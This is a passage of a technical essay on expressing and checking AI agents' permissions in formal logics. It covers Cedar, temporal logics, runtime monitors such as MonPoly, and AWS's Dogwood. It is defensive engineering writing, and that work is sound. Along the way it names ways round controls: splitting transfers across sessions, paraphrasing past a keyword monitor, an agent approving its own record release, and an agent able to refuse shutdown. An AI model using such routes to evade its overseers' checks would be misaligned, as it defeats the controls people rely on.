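permit(principal, action == Action::"Transfer", resource)
when { context.amount <= 500 }
unless { !resource.verified };

forbid(principal, action == Action::"Transfer", resource)
when { context.alarm };
```

The symbol ! means "not". Cedar allows a request if at least one *permit* applies and no *forbid* does. The *forbid* above therefore enforces Rule 1, as long as *context.alarm* is correct.

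A Cedar policy applies to every request, so it has an implicit "for every" at the front. Inside a condition, Cedar has no quantifiers, recursion or general loops. Rule 2 needs "some employee", so the application has to look for a verifier and set *resource.verified* itself. Cedar's *in* operator tests whether someone belongs to a group through any chain of subgroups. It can do this without computing reachability because the engine receives a ready-made list of each object's ancestors, as Torlak explains in *Cedar*, a slide deck on the language. In both cases, the program that supplies the data has to evaluate part of the rule.

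In return, Cedar's analysis is decidable. A *symbolic compiler* translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver. The hard part is the group hierarchy, because an ordinary description of it needs quantifiers to say that, for all *x*, *y* and *z*, if *x* is in *y* and *y* is in *z*, then *x* is in *z*. Torlak's solution uses the fact that a policy can only refer to a finite set of objects. The compiler works out a list that is certain to include all of them and writes the hierarchy's rules only for those objects. This is propositional expansion again, but the list comes from the policy, so the result also holds for companies with more users and groups.

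The analysis is *sound*, meaning that any property it confirms holds for every possible request. It is also *complete*, meaning that if it reports a violation, some request violates the property. Cutler and colleagues found that translating and solving a question about their example policies took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

They also modeled Cedar in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved that *forbid* always overrides *permit*, that Cedar denies anything no policy permits, and that the engine can skip irrelevant policies without changing the decision. They also proved that policies accepted by the validator, which checks them against a description of the application's data, cannot cause type errors as long as the data match that description. This matters because the engine ignores any policy that causes an error, according to *How We Built Cedar*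 (2024). If the application did not supply *context.alarm*, the engine would ignore the *forbid* above and the transfer could go through.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes further proofs that the symbolic compiler is sound and complete. All these proofs are about the Lean model, but the engine that handles real requests is a separate program in Rust. Engineers compare the two by running both on large numbers of random inputs. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) concludes that this moves trust elsewhere but does not eliminate it. Torlak counts 26 bugs found by the random testing, compared with six found when a proof failed.

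### Does the new policy allow anything the old one did not?

Suppose an engineer changes the exception in the payments policy from

`unless { !resource.verified }`

to

`unless { !resource.verified && context.amount > 200 }`

The extra condition may look stricter. To find out, an SMT solver looks for a request that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. The *forbid* is the same in both versions, so assume that the alarm is off. The solver then needs to satisfy

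amount ≤ 500 ∧ (verified ∨ amount ≤ 200) ∧ ¬(amount ≤ 500 ∧ verified)

The amount is at most $500, so the last part can only be true if the account is unverified. The middle part then requires an amount of at most $200. The solver can return a $150 transfer to an unverified account, which the old policy blocked and Rule 2 forbids. The reverse query, for a request that only the old policy allows, has no solution, so the new policy is strictly more permissive. AWS illustrates the same mistake with a hypothetical discount policy, where adding a condition to an exception newly allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items.

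The same query can compare a policy with a fixed boundary. *AutoCedar* (2026), a system in which a language model drafts Cedar policies, relies on the fact that many requirements can be written as Cedar policies too. For Rule 2, the boundary would permit transfers only to accounts marked as verified, and the check would look for a request that the policy allows but the boundary does not.

NVIDIA applies this method in OpenShell, its software for running agents in isolated environments. A long-running agent may need new permissions partway through a task, and *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) introduces containment queries to examine such changes. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the policy prover can establish that an agent's permissions stay within the operator's boundary or identify a specific action that exceeds it. The check covers only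 the permissions in the prover's model, so a route that the model leaves out could still be open. OpenShell is now adopting Cedar, and *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives decidable policy comparison as one of the reasons. AWS Greenlight also uses automated reasoning to find access beyond what a company approved, according to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026).

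Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) identifies this as a limitation for agents whose permissions depend on the order of their actions. Cedar therefore cannot enforce Rule 3 unless the application tracks approvals itself. It cannot enforce Rule 5 on its own either. Under the original policy, an agent could make twenty transfers of $300 to verified accounts within an hour, and Cedar would allow every one, although they total $6,000.

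## What does time add, and what does it cost?

A propositional formula or a Cedar policy concerns a single moment, so a separate program had to track the order of events in Rule 3. A temporal logic formula can express that order directly.

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, added two operators to propositional logic: G, "at every step from now on", and F, "at some step from now on". Two kinds of claim about programs motivated the choice. Some claims must hold at every moment, for example that two programs never use a shared resource at once. Others connect two moments, for example that an operating system eventually grants each request it receives. Rule 4 has the same form as the claim about the operating system:

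G(complaint → F answer)

LTL as people use it today also has X ("next") and U ("until"). At step *i* of a trace:

- X A is true if there is a step *i* + 1 and A is true there.
- A U B is true if B is true at some step *j*, which may be *i* or later, and A is true at every step from *i* up to the one before *j*.
- F A abbreviates true U A, and G A abbreviates ¬F ¬A.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 1. Pnueli left out operators for the past because the future ones were enough for the purpose, but in 1985 he and two colleagues made the case for bringing them back:

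- Y A ("yesterday") is true if there is a previous step and A is true there.
- A S B ("since") is true if B is true now or was true at some earlier step, and A has been true at every step after that one, including the current one.
- O A ("once") abbreviates true S A, and H A ("historically") abbreviates ¬O ¬A.

For Rule 3, let *approved* and *transfer* refer to one particular refund. The rule becomes

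G(transfer → Y O approved)

where Y makes sure that the approval came at an earlier step. Now suppose that a customer complains, an employee approves the refund, the agent pays it and answers the complaint, and the customer complains again.

| Step | True atoms | F answer | complaint → F answer | Y O approved | transfer → Y O approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | complaint | true | true | false | true |
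| 2 | approved | true | true | false | true |
| 3 | transfer | true | true | true | true |
| 4 | answer | true | true | true | true |
| 5 | complaint | false | false | true | true |

A program fills in the column for F from the bottom up and the column for O from the top down. If the log ends here, Rule 3 holds, but step 5 makes Rule 4 fail. If the agent answers at step 6, every entry for Rule 4 becomes true, but no later step can change the entries for Rule 3.

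Both formulas are a little too permissive. The one for Rule 4 accepts a single answer to any number of open complaints, because *answer* doesn't record which complaint it belongs to. Fixing that takes objects as well as time. The one for Rule 3 lets the agent pay the refund twice on one approval, which LTL can fix:

G(transfer → Y(¬transfer S approved))

The part after the arrow is true exactly when an unused approval is on file, so it replaces the memory atom *on-file* from the section on propositional logic. Because the formula now defines this condition, a program that analyzes the rule together with G ¬approved will correctly conclude that the agent can never pay.

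### Traces that end

Agents' logs are finite, and De Giacomo and Vardi show in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that some familiar formulas change meaning on finite traces. Finite-trace LTL has the same grammar as standard LTL, but at the last step X A is false for every A, because there is no next step. The formula ¬X true therefore holds only at the last step and can be used as an atom, *last*.

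On an infinite trace, G F check means that the agent checks the alarm infinitely often. On a finite trace, it requires F check to be true at the last step too, which happens only if the agent checks the alarm at that step. G F check and F G check then both mean only that the agent checks the alarm at the last step. An engineer who copies such a formula from a textbook into a program that evaluates finished logs will get a nearly useless rule. Rule 4 keeps a sensible meaning because it has an implication between its G and its F.

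### Safety and liveness

A transfer without approval breaks Rule 3 as soon as it happens, and nothing the agent does later can repair that. An open complaint can always still get an answer. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned this difference into two definitions for infinite traces:

- A property is a *safety property* if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, a finite beginning that no continuation can rescue.
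- A property is a *liveness property* if every finite trace has at least one continuation that satisfies it, so that there are no bad prefixes.

Rules 1, 2, 3 and 5 are safety properties and Rule 4 is a liveness property. Many rules are neither, such as ¬transfer U approved, which forbids a transfer before approval and also requires that approval eventually arrive. An auditor can find a violation of the prohibition in a log, but never a violation of the requirement, because approval could still arrive after the log ends.

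Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any property P, let S contain all traces that have no bad prefix for P, and let L contain all traces that are in P or outside S. A trace is in both S and L exactly when it is in P. S is a safety property by construction. L is a liveness property because every finite trace has a continuation in L. If a finite trace has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, it is a bad prefix, so all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L. The theorem doesn't apply to Rules 6 and 7, because a probability or a comparison between two customers isn't a set of allowed traces.

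The safety and liveness halves of a rule need different proofs. To prove a safety property, an engineer usually finds a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. A liveness proof needs a quantity that keeps falling and can't fall forever. If the agent keeps answering complaints and always takes the oldest one, the number of complaints ahead of any given complaint falls with each answer until it reaches zero.

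Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided that the system has at least two states. For example, one weaker version of Rule 1 is "keep Rule 1, or from some step on only send emails", and another is "keep Rule 1, or from some step on only look up accounts". No finite log can refute either version, because the agent might still only send emails, or only look up accounts, from then on. But no trace can end in both ways, so a trace that satisfies both versions satisfies Rule 1. A company that classifies its rules one by one can therefore miss that a finite log can refute several of them together, even if it can't refute any one alone.

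### Exactly what LTL can express

Temporal operators and quantifiers turn out to be closely related. Treat the steps of a trace as the objects of a database, with a one-place predicate for each atom and x < y for "step *x* comes before step *y*". Rule 3 for one transfer is then

∀x (transfer(x) → ∃y (y < x ∧ approved(y)))

Hans Kamp proved in 1968 that temporal logic with "until" and "since" can express exactly the conditions on a step that first-order logic can express in this vocabulary. Translating temporal logic into first-order logic is easy, since each operator has a first-order definition like those listed above. For the other direction, *A Proof of Kamp's theorem* (Rabinovich, 2014) breaks first-order formulas down into patterns. A pattern lists a few steps in order, with a condition on each and a condition on the steps in between, such as "an approval, then no alarm until a transfer".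 Nested uses of "until" and "since" can describe any such pattern. The hard part is showing that the negation of a pattern is also a combination of patterns.

LTL and first-order logic over steps have equal expressive power, and satisfiability is decidable for both, but it is much harder to decide for first-order logic. The problem is PSPACE-complete for LTL, whereas for first-order logic no fixed stack of exponentials (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) bounds the running time. However, Rabinovich notes that for some first-order formulas, every temporal equivalent is longer by more than any fixed stack of exponentials.

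LTL can express rules judged from the first step without past operators. Rule 3 for one transfer becomes G ¬transfer ∨ (¬transfer U (approved ∧ ¬transfer)), which is correct but harder to read. In the worst case, removing the past operators makes a formula exponentially longer, according to *Automated Reasoning in Temporal DL-Lite* (2020).

Kamp's theorem also carries over the limits of first-order logic. First-order formulas that refer only to the order of entries can't express that a log has an even number of them, so LTL can't either. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, found a limit that is closer to practice. Suppose the agent must check the fraud alarm at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and may also check it at other steps. A natural attempt is

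check ∧ G(check → X ¬check) ∧ G(¬check → X check)

but this forces checks and other steps to alternate, so it rejects an agent that checks the alarm at every step.

No other LTL formula works either. If an agent checks at every step except one, the rule allows the missed check at step 12 but not at step 13. Wolper proved that a formula with *n* uses of X has the same truth value on all traces whose only missed check is at step *n* + 2 or later, so a formula with ten uses of X can't distinguish these two cases. Ten uses of X reach at most ten steps ahead, which isn't far enough. F, G and U do reach the missed check, but their truth depends only on which situations occur and in what order, and moving the missed check one step later only adds another copy of a situation that already occurs. The same argument works for a formula with more uses of X if the missed check comes later.

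Regular expressions can count in twos. In their notation, a semicolon means "followed by" and a star means "repeated any number of times". De Giacomo and Vardi's *linear dynamic logic* for finite traces builds them into two operators. [ρ]A means that A is true at every step that one can reach from here by a stretch of the trace matching the expression ρ, and ⟨ρ⟩A means that A is true at some such step. The rule about the alarm becomes

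[(true ; true)\*] check

The expression moves ahead two steps at a time, so from step 1 it reaches exactly the odd-numbered steps. Similarly, ⟨true ; (true ; true)\*⟩ last is true exactly when the log has an even number of entries. Wolper had already extended LTL with operators defined by grammars. Satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for both extensions, as it is for LTL. Hardware engineers have combined temporal logic with regular expressions for years in the specification languages ForSpec and PSL.

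Linear dynamic logic on finite traces can express exactly the rules that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton is a program that reads the log once and has a fixed number of memory states. The logic can't express "There have never been more transfers than approvals", because a fixed number of memory states can't distinguish every possible number of unused approvals. The memory atoms in the section on propositional logic had the same limit.

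### Rules about what could happen

"It is always still possible to shut the agent down" concerns runs that may never take place. An LTL formula is true or false of one run, and a model satisfies it if every run does. *Branching-time* logics add two quantifiers over runs: A for "on every run from here" and E for "on some run from here". In the best known of them, computation tree logic (CTL), each temporal operator must come directly after an A or an E. The shutdown rule becomes

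AG EF off

which means that from every state the system can reach, some run leads to a state in which the agent is off.

Kim's lecture slides, *Temporal Logic*, give a short proof that LTL can't express the rule that shutdown must always remain possible. In one model, a running agent can at each step either keep running or shut down, after which it stays off. This model satisfies the rule. Deleting the transition from running to off makes shutdown impossible. But every remaining run was already a run of the original model, so any LTL formula that was true on all the original runs is still true on all the remaining ones. A log of an agent that nobody ever tried to stop could also come from either model.

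AG EF off is also weaker than it may sound, because it doesn't specify who chooses the run. It is true of an agent that can refuse every shutdown request, as long as the model contains a run on which the agent complies. An engineer can add an atom *press* for the operator's button and require two more formulas. The LTL formula G(press → X off) means that whenever the button is pressed, the agent is off at the next step. The CTL formula AG(off ∨ EX press) means that whenever the agent is running, the button can be pressed at the next step.

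CTL, in turn, cannot express some rules that LTL can. Suppose the company wants the fraud alarm to stay off from some point on. With *clear* for "the alarm is off", the LTL formula is F G clear. The obvious CTL version, AF AG clear, is too strong. In a model where the alarm can come on at any step, but only once and for one step, every run is eventually clear for good. However, on the run where the alarm never comes on, it always still could, so that run never reaches a state from which all continuations are clear. Replacing AG with EG makes the formula too weak. Emerson and Halpern (1986) proved in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited* that no CTL formula can express this rule. They also defined CTL\*, which contains both languages because it allows A or E before any LTL formula.

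Their paper replied to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who had concluded that linear time was better for reasoning about concurrent programs. Emerson and Halpern agreed that linear time is generally adequate for verifying an existing program, because engineers want a property to hold on every run. They argued that branching time is needed when a specification has to guarantee that certain options remain open. De Giacomo and Vardi give an example from planning, where a linear-time formula can require that an action happen only when its precondition is true, but not that the action be possible whenever its precondition is true. For an agent that people may need to interrupt, some of the most important requirements are that certain options remain open.

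### What the temporal tasks cost

Pnueli's method for model checking Rule 4 is to draw the model as a graph and delete every state in which the agent answers. The system can violate the rule exactly when an endless path remains that starts at a reachable state with a complaint. Pnueli counts only fair paths, on which no part of the system waits forever for its turn. Otherwise, a path on which the computer never runs the agent's program would count as a violation by the agent.

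For arbitrary formulas, the time needed for model checking depends on the language. Kim gives an upper bound for LTL and CTL\* proportional to the size of the model times 2 to the power of the formula's length. For CTL, the bound is proportional to the size of the model times the formula's length. With a model of a million states and transitions and a formula of length 20, that is about a trillion operations for LTL and CTL\* and 20 million for CTL. The order is reversed for satisfiability, which is PSPACE-complete for LTL but EXPTIME-complete for CTL. A team that mainly compares policies thus has a reason to prefer LTL, even if its model checker would run faster on CTL.

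De Giacomo and Vardi show why satisfiability is hard for finite-trace LTL by translating planning problems into it. One formula requires each action's precondition to be true one step before the action, others describe what the action changes and what stays the same, and the last requires the goal to be true eventually. The formulas are satisfiable together exactly when a plan exists. Planning without a length limit is PSPACE-complete, so satisfiability is at least as hard.

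LTL synthesis takes doubly exponential time because a controller has to choose an action at every step, while a formula with F or U doesn't fix when its condition will be met. A nondeterministic automaton can guess when, and needs up to exponentially many states. A controller can't rely on guesses, so the algorithm builds a deterministic automaton that tracks every combination of them, which adds a second exponential. A formula with only past operators requires no guessing, because its truth at the current step is already settled. Synthesis for the backward-looking logic that Aminof and colleagues extended therefore takes only singly exponential time.

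*Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2015) shows that finite traces don't lower the worst-case complexity of synthesis. But they make the deterministic automata much easier to build in practice, and Aminof and colleagues credit finite traces for synthesis tools that scale better than any earlier ones. Robotics engineers often also restrict which formulas can be used.

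### Putting a clock in the formula

LTL counts steps, so an answer after ten years satisfies Rule 4. Pnueli mentioned the question of whether a system responds within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds, but set it aside. *Metric temporal logic* (MTL) adds time windows to the operators. "Every complaint gets an answer within 24 hours" becomes

G(complaint → F≤24h answer)

The deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, because a log with 24 hours without an answer is a bad prefix. Time windows can also constrain past events. If approvals expire after 30 minutes, Rule 3 for one transfer becomes G(transfer → Y O approved) together with G(transfer → O≤30min approved).

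Laroussinie, in *On model-checking durational Kripke structures*, lists model checking for LTL with time bounds as undecidable if times are real numbers. If they are whole numbers, it is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Whole-number time bounds make formulas shorter but don't express anything that plain LTL can't. In a model that takes one step per millisecond, an engineer could write the 24-hour deadline in plain LTL by nesting the "next" operator X 86,400,000 times. A time bound needs only the eight digits of that number, and this difference in length accounts for the exponential memory.

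If time is real-valued, formulas can describe the Turing machines from the previous section. The events within one hour represent the machine's tape, one event per cell, and the events in the next hour represent the tape one step later. With a window that means "exactly one hour later", a formula can require each cell that the machine isn't writing on to reappear in the same position, and forbid cells that have no original an hour earlier. An hour of real-valued time can hold any number of events, so the tape can be as long as the machine needs. An algorithm for satisfiability could then determine which machines stop, which no algorithm can do.

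In 1991, Rajeev Alur, Tomás Feder and Thomas Henzinger showed that the undecidability comes from allowing exact time constraints. Their *metric interval temporal logic* (MITL) requires every time window to have some width. It allows "between 59 and 61 minutes later" but not "exactly 60 minutes later", so a formula can no longer match each of arbitrarily many closely spaced events with its own copy. This makes satisfiability and model checking decidable again, though both still take exponential memory in the worst case. The restriction matters little to the payments company, because deadlines and expiry times are windows with some width.

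Joël Ouaknine and James Worrell proved in 2005 that, even with exact times, satisfiability for MTL is decidable over finite sequences of timestamped events if formulas look only forward and are evaluated only at those events. A formula can then still require a copy of every cell, but it can't rule out extra cells appearing between the copies, so the simulated machine can make mistakes. The worst-case running time still grows faster than any fixed stack of exponentials, and the problem remains undecidable over infinite sequences.

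MTL and MITL both provide the one-hour window that Rule 5 needs. Rule 5 also requires adding up the dollars the agent sent during that hour, but the operators in these logics only test whether something is true at some or all moments within a window.

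## What happens when a rule needs both objects and time?

LTL can state Rule 3 for one refund, and first-order logic can talk about any number of payments at one moment. The full rule needs both, because it has to match every payment, including payments nobody has requested yet, with its own earlier approval. *First-order LTL* makes this possible by allowing predicates and quantifiers inside temporal formulas. Let transfer(p, a, m) mean that payment number *p* sends *m* dollars to account *a*, and let approved(p, a, m) mean that an employee approves exactly that payment. Rule 3 becomes

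G ∀p ∀a ∀m (transfer(p, a, m) → Y(¬transfer(p, a, m) S approved(p, a, m)))

An approval doesn't count if it is for another account or amount, or if the agent has already used it. Quantifiers also fix a problem with Rule 4. A single answer could satisfy its LTL version after any number of complaints, whereas G ∀c (complaint(c) → F answer(c)) requires an answer to each complaint.

*Metric first-order temporal logic* (MFOTL) adds time windows, so the formula above is also an MFOTL formula. Rule 5 needs such a window and also a sum, which basic MFOTL lacks but an extension provides:

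G (sum of m over all (p, a, m) with O≤1h transfer(p, a, m) ≤ 5,000)

Checking the preceding hour at each transfer is enough, because if the agent sends more than $5,000 within some hour, the total will be too high at the last transfer of that hour. The payment number distinguishes two transfers of $2,000, since a table of amounts alone would contain 2,000 only once.

### Why no program can list the valid formulas

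Policy analysis is already undecidable for first-order logic, but a program can at least list all the valid formulas. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every valid first-order formula has a proof, so a program that generates all possible proofs will eventually prove each valid formula. No program can produce such a list for first-order LTL.

The reason is that temporal operators can express that there are only finitely many objects. Suppose that the collection of objects stays the same throughout a trace, and that an auditor inspects them. Call this formula *Finite*:

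G ∀x ∀y (inspected(x) ∧ inspected(y) → x = y) ∧ F ∀x O inspected(x)

The first half allows at most one inspection per step, and the second requires that at some step the auditor has inspected everything. Only finitely many steps come before that one, so there can be only finitely many objects. Conversely, an auditor can inspect any finite collection at one object per step.

For any ordinary first-order formula *A* that doesn't mention inspections, the formula Finite → *A* is valid exactly when *A* is true in every finite database. A program that listed the valid formulas of first-order LTL could therefore be used to list every such *A* that is true in all finite databases. Another program could search the finite databases, in order of size, for one in which *A* is false. One of the two programs would always succeed, which would give an algorithm for the problem that Trakhtenbrot proved undecidable.

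So every proof system for first-order LTL fails to prove some valid formulas. Even if one temporal policy implies another, a company can't count on any program to eventually confirm it.

### Following one object at a time

In 2000, Ian Hodkinson, Frank Wolter and Michael Zakharyaschev found a restriction that can restore decidability. A formula is *monodic* if every part of it that begins with a temporal operator, or joins two formulas with "until" or "since", has at most one free variable, meaning one that no quantifier inside that part controls. The new version of Rule 4 is monodic, because the only free variable in F answer(c) is *c*. Rule 3 isn't, because its "since" part has three free variables, *p*, *a* and *m*.

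Sometimes a small change is enough. If the payment system fixes the account and amount when it creates a payment number, Rule 3 can refer to the number alone:

G ∀p (transfer(p) → Y(¬transfer(p) S approved(p)))

This version is monodic, but it relies on the payment system to keep the account and amount from changing. In Rule 2, "some employee has verified the account at some time" is not monodic when written as ∃e O verified(e, a), but the equivalent formula O ∃e verified(e, a) is monodic.

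The restriction helps because an algorithm can describe each object separately by listing which parts of the formula are true of it. A formula with *k* such parts allows at most 2ᵏ descriptions. The algorithm only needs to track which descriptions occur at each step and which can follow which. If a temporal operator could connect two objects, the algorithm would also have to track pairs, and lasting connections between objects can represent the tape of a Turing machine.

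The first-order part of a monodic formula must also belong to a suitable decidable fragment, such as the guarded or two-variable fragment, because *Finite* is monodic, and so is Finite → A for every first-order *A*. Hodkinson, Wolter and Zakharyaschev also left out the equality sign. Adding it can make some of these fragments undecidable again. The monodic versions of Rules 2, 3 and 4 meet all these conditions, but Rule 5 doesn't, because it contains a sum.

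### Why monitoring still works

A monitor checks only one trace, and at every step the trace so far is a finite set of tables. MonPoly, developed at ETH Zurich, and its formally verified successor VeriMon use ordinary database operations on these tables. For each part of a formula, they compute the rows that make that part true. "And" joins two tables, "for some" deletes a column, and "and not" removes rows.

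For Rule 3, the monitor needs to remember one table, which contains the unused approvals. At each step it does three things:

1. It reports every transfer that isn't in the table.
2. It deletes the rows for transfers that have just happened.
3. It adds the approvals that have just arrived.

Here are five events:

| Step | Event | Violation | Unused approvals afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approved(71, 4032, 400) | none | (71, 4032, 400) |
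| 2 | approved(72, 5518, 900) | none | (71, 4032, 400), (72, 5518, 900) |
| 3 | transfer(71, 4032, 400) | none | (72, 5518, 900) |
| 4 | transfer(71, 4032, 400) | approval already used | (72, 5518, 900) |
| 5 | transfer(72, 5518, 950) | wrong amount | (72, 5518, 900) |

Because the table can grow, this method has no fixed limit on the number of payments, unlike the memory atoms in the section on propositional logic. If approvals never expire, the table may keep growing. With a 30-minute limit, the monitor can store each approval's time and delete rows older than that.

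MonPoly's tables have to be finite, which restricts the formulas it accepts. Infinitely many combinations of *p*, *a* and *m* satisfy ¬approved(p, a, m), so MonPoly can't evaluate that formula alone. It can evaluate transfer(p, a, m) ∧ ¬approved(p, a, m), because it only has to consider the combinations that appear in transfers. MonPoly also requires a deadline for any condition about the future. It can check that each complaint gets an answer within 24 hours by waiting until the 24 hours have passed, but it rejects Rule 4 without a deadline.

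DejaVu, a monitor by Klaus Havelund, Doron Peled and Dogan Ulus, numbers each new value, writes the number in binary and stores sets of rows as binary decision diagrams over the bits. One reserved number stands for all values that haven't appeared yet, so DejaVu can represent infinite sets such as "every payment that nobody has approved" and accept "not" anywhere in a formula. However, it can test only whether two values are equal, not which is larger, and its basic version has no time windows. It can monitor Rule 3 but not Rule 5.

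In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) ran MonPoly and DejaVu on 18 traces of a simulated agent that arranges medical evacuations. MonPoly found violations of the temporal rules at the same six steps where their own monitor had found them. DejaVu, which was given the rules without their time windows, found five and missed a flight that had every clearance but left too late for an urgent casualty.

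### Dogwood: temporal rules for tool calls

AWS released Dogwood in mid-2026 as an open-source extension of Cedar whose policies can also contain a `when temporal` clause about earlier events. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* describes four operators built on a core subset of MFOTL:

- `formerly` tests whether something happened within a time window.
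- `count_within` counts how often it happened.
- `count_distinct_within` counts how many different values occurred.
- `sum_within` adds up a quantity.

The version in AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, has slightly different syntax. AWS's *Temporal policies* lists `formerly within`, `since within`, `count` and `sum`. Adapting an example there about selling shares gives a first version of Rule 3:

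```
permit(principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Transfer", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"Approve"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.payment: context.input.payment,
    input.account: context.input.account,
    input.amount: context.input.amount,
    output.granted: true
  }
};
```

The three middle lines require the payment number, account and amount in the recorded approval to equal those in the current request. The shared variables *p*, *a* and *m* impose the same requirement in the MFOTL formula.

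This policy would let the agent pay twice on one approval. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows how to prevent that by using `since` to permit a transfer only if no transfer has completed since the latest approval. Its example doesn't compare accounts or amounts, so Rule 3 also needs the field constraints above. Even then, two transfers that the agent requests at the same moment can both pass, because neither has completed when Dogwood checks the other. A second policy can prevent this by counting requests for the same payment number and forbidding the transfer if there is more than one.

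The difference between requests and completed calls matters for Rule 5 too. Dogwood records a *request* event when it authorizes a tool call and a *response* event when the tool returns successfully. InfoQ retells AWS's example of an agent that requests three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 cap:

| Transfer | Total if the policy sums requests | Decision | Total if it sums responses | Decision |
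|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2,000 | allow | $0 | allow |
| Second | $4,000 | allow | $0 | allow |
| Third | $6,000 | deny | $0 | allow |

The two policies differ by one word, but the one that sums responses lets $6,000 go out. Summing requests is safer, although a transfer that fails after authorization still counts toward the cap.

AWS's budget policy sums over pairs of an amount and a time point. The time point keeps several transfers of $1,000 from being counted as one, as the payment number does in the MFOTL formula for Rule 5.

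### What a session leaves out

On AgentCore, a temporal policy sees only events from the current session. The caller chooses the session ID, and a new session starts with an empty history. An agent could send $15,000 within an hour, $5,000 in each of three sessions, without breaking the policy in any of them. AWS therefore warns that its rate limit is not a security control against a determined caller. Rule 3 is also too strict in one respect, because an approval in one session can't authorize a transfer in another.

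AWS lists further limits. Sessions don't extend across AWS accounts or Regions, so the gateway and all its tools have to be in the same account and Region. Any other software that a request passes through has to forward a token that connects the request to its session. A time window can be at most 24 hours long, so yesterday's approval may no longer count. Adding or changing a temporal policy ends open sessions, and their replacements start without a history, so a company that tightens its hourly cap in the middle of the day also resets the totals.

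Dogwood can't express Rule 4 yet, because its conditions look only backward. According to InfoQ, AWS plans to add liveness properties.

### Can anyone analyze the temporal rules?

Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work on temporal conditions, which InfoQ reports is why AWS created a separate language for them instead of adding them to Cedar. The loss is significant because AWS had justified choosing Cedar by arguing that policies need to be easier to reason about than the agent's behavior. Engineers can still use Cedar's tools to check whether a new Cedar policy permits anything the old one didn't, but they can't use them to run the same check on two approval rules that depend on different histories.

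Dogwood's interpreter turns each temporal condition into a field in the Cedar request and fills it in from the event log before Cedar decides. An analyzer could treat the field as an unknown atom, but it would then consider combinations of values that no history can produce. The same problem arose with the memory atom *on-file* when its update law was missing.

AWS announced a related service, Greenlight, on December 1, 2026, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*. It is in preview. A language model drafts rules from a company's documents and logs, and automated reasoning then checks them for conflicts. Pogorelec adds that teams can see which recorded tool calls a proposed rule would have blocked. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that the checks also cover combinations of access that could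 lead to an unintended action.

Greenlight appears to analyze at least some temporal rules. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson describes rules that can depend on what has already happened in a task, and a solver that searches every order of tool calls for one that breaks a rule. This would provide some of the analysis that Dogwood lacks. It is unclear from Dickson's description whether Greenlight can analyze Dogwood policies or only a more restricted kind of temporal rule.

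The undecidability results don't rule out such a service. It can restrict the rules, use a finite model of the agent's tools or sometimes return no answer. Dickson notes that some of Greenlight's checks are inconclusive. Greenlight's proofs also assume that tools correctly report what they did. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof won't catch the error.

### A rule that needs chains as well

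MFOTL cannot express some rules about data either. In the evacuation scenario of Kekatos and colleagues, a casualty record may stay only on permitted computers, and no chain of open channels may lead from the record to a forbidden computer. They prove that no single MFOTL formula expresses this rule for networks of every size.

A trace with one step shows why adding temporal operators doesn't help. On such a trace, Y A is false, O A means the same as A, and A S B means the same as B. The future operators also become trivial, so every MFOTL formula reduces to an ordinary first-order formula. The rings example showed that first-order formulas can't express chains of every length.

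Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that this result alone has little practical effect. For a known network of 20 computers, a formula can list all chains of up to 19 channels. If it names the channels open at the start, it becomes wrong as soon as the agent opens another. A formula that looks up the open channels at each step avoids this problem, but someone still has to fix the maximum number of computers in advance. The proof also doesn't apply to temporal logics with recursion, which can follow chains as Datalog does.

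Their own solution uses three monitors, one for locations, one for time and one for text, and combines their verdicts. In one of their examples, an agent obtains the protective marking for a medical aircraft, plans a route across the front line, changes the free text of the cargo list to mention ammunition, and then sends the aircraft across. Each call is permissible by itself, so detecting the violation requires considering the aircraft's location, the earlier marking and the text together.

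They tested nine attacks on the evacuation agent and nine parallel attacks on a logistics agent, with the same results for both:

| Monitors in use | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 |
| Any one | 7 of 9 |
| Best pair (location and text) | 3 of 9 |
| All three, blocking definite violations | 1 of 9 |
| All three, also blocking suspected violations | 0 of 9 |

None of these settings blocked any of the nine legitimate traces for each agent. A guardrail that checked each call separately let six attacks through and blocked three legitimate traces. In 400 randomly varied scenarios for each agent, the three monitors together missed no attacks, while the best pair missed 27.7% of them.

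These results support checking all three kinds of condition, but they don't show that the monitors have to be separate programs. Kekatos and colleagues say that a single monitor for a richer logic may be possible, but they didn't test one. They also designed the attacks themselves. Their text monitor only looks for fixed keywords, so an attacker could evade it by paraphrasing.

The same experiments exposed a weakness that also affects Rule 3. The agent had access to the tool that grants approvals, so it approved its own release of a record, which satisfied the temporal rule. The researchers fixed this by recording who issued each approval and ignoring any that came from the agent. For the payments agent, *approved* needs a fourth place for the approver, and the formula must require that the approver is not the agent.

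## What do probabilities and rewards add?

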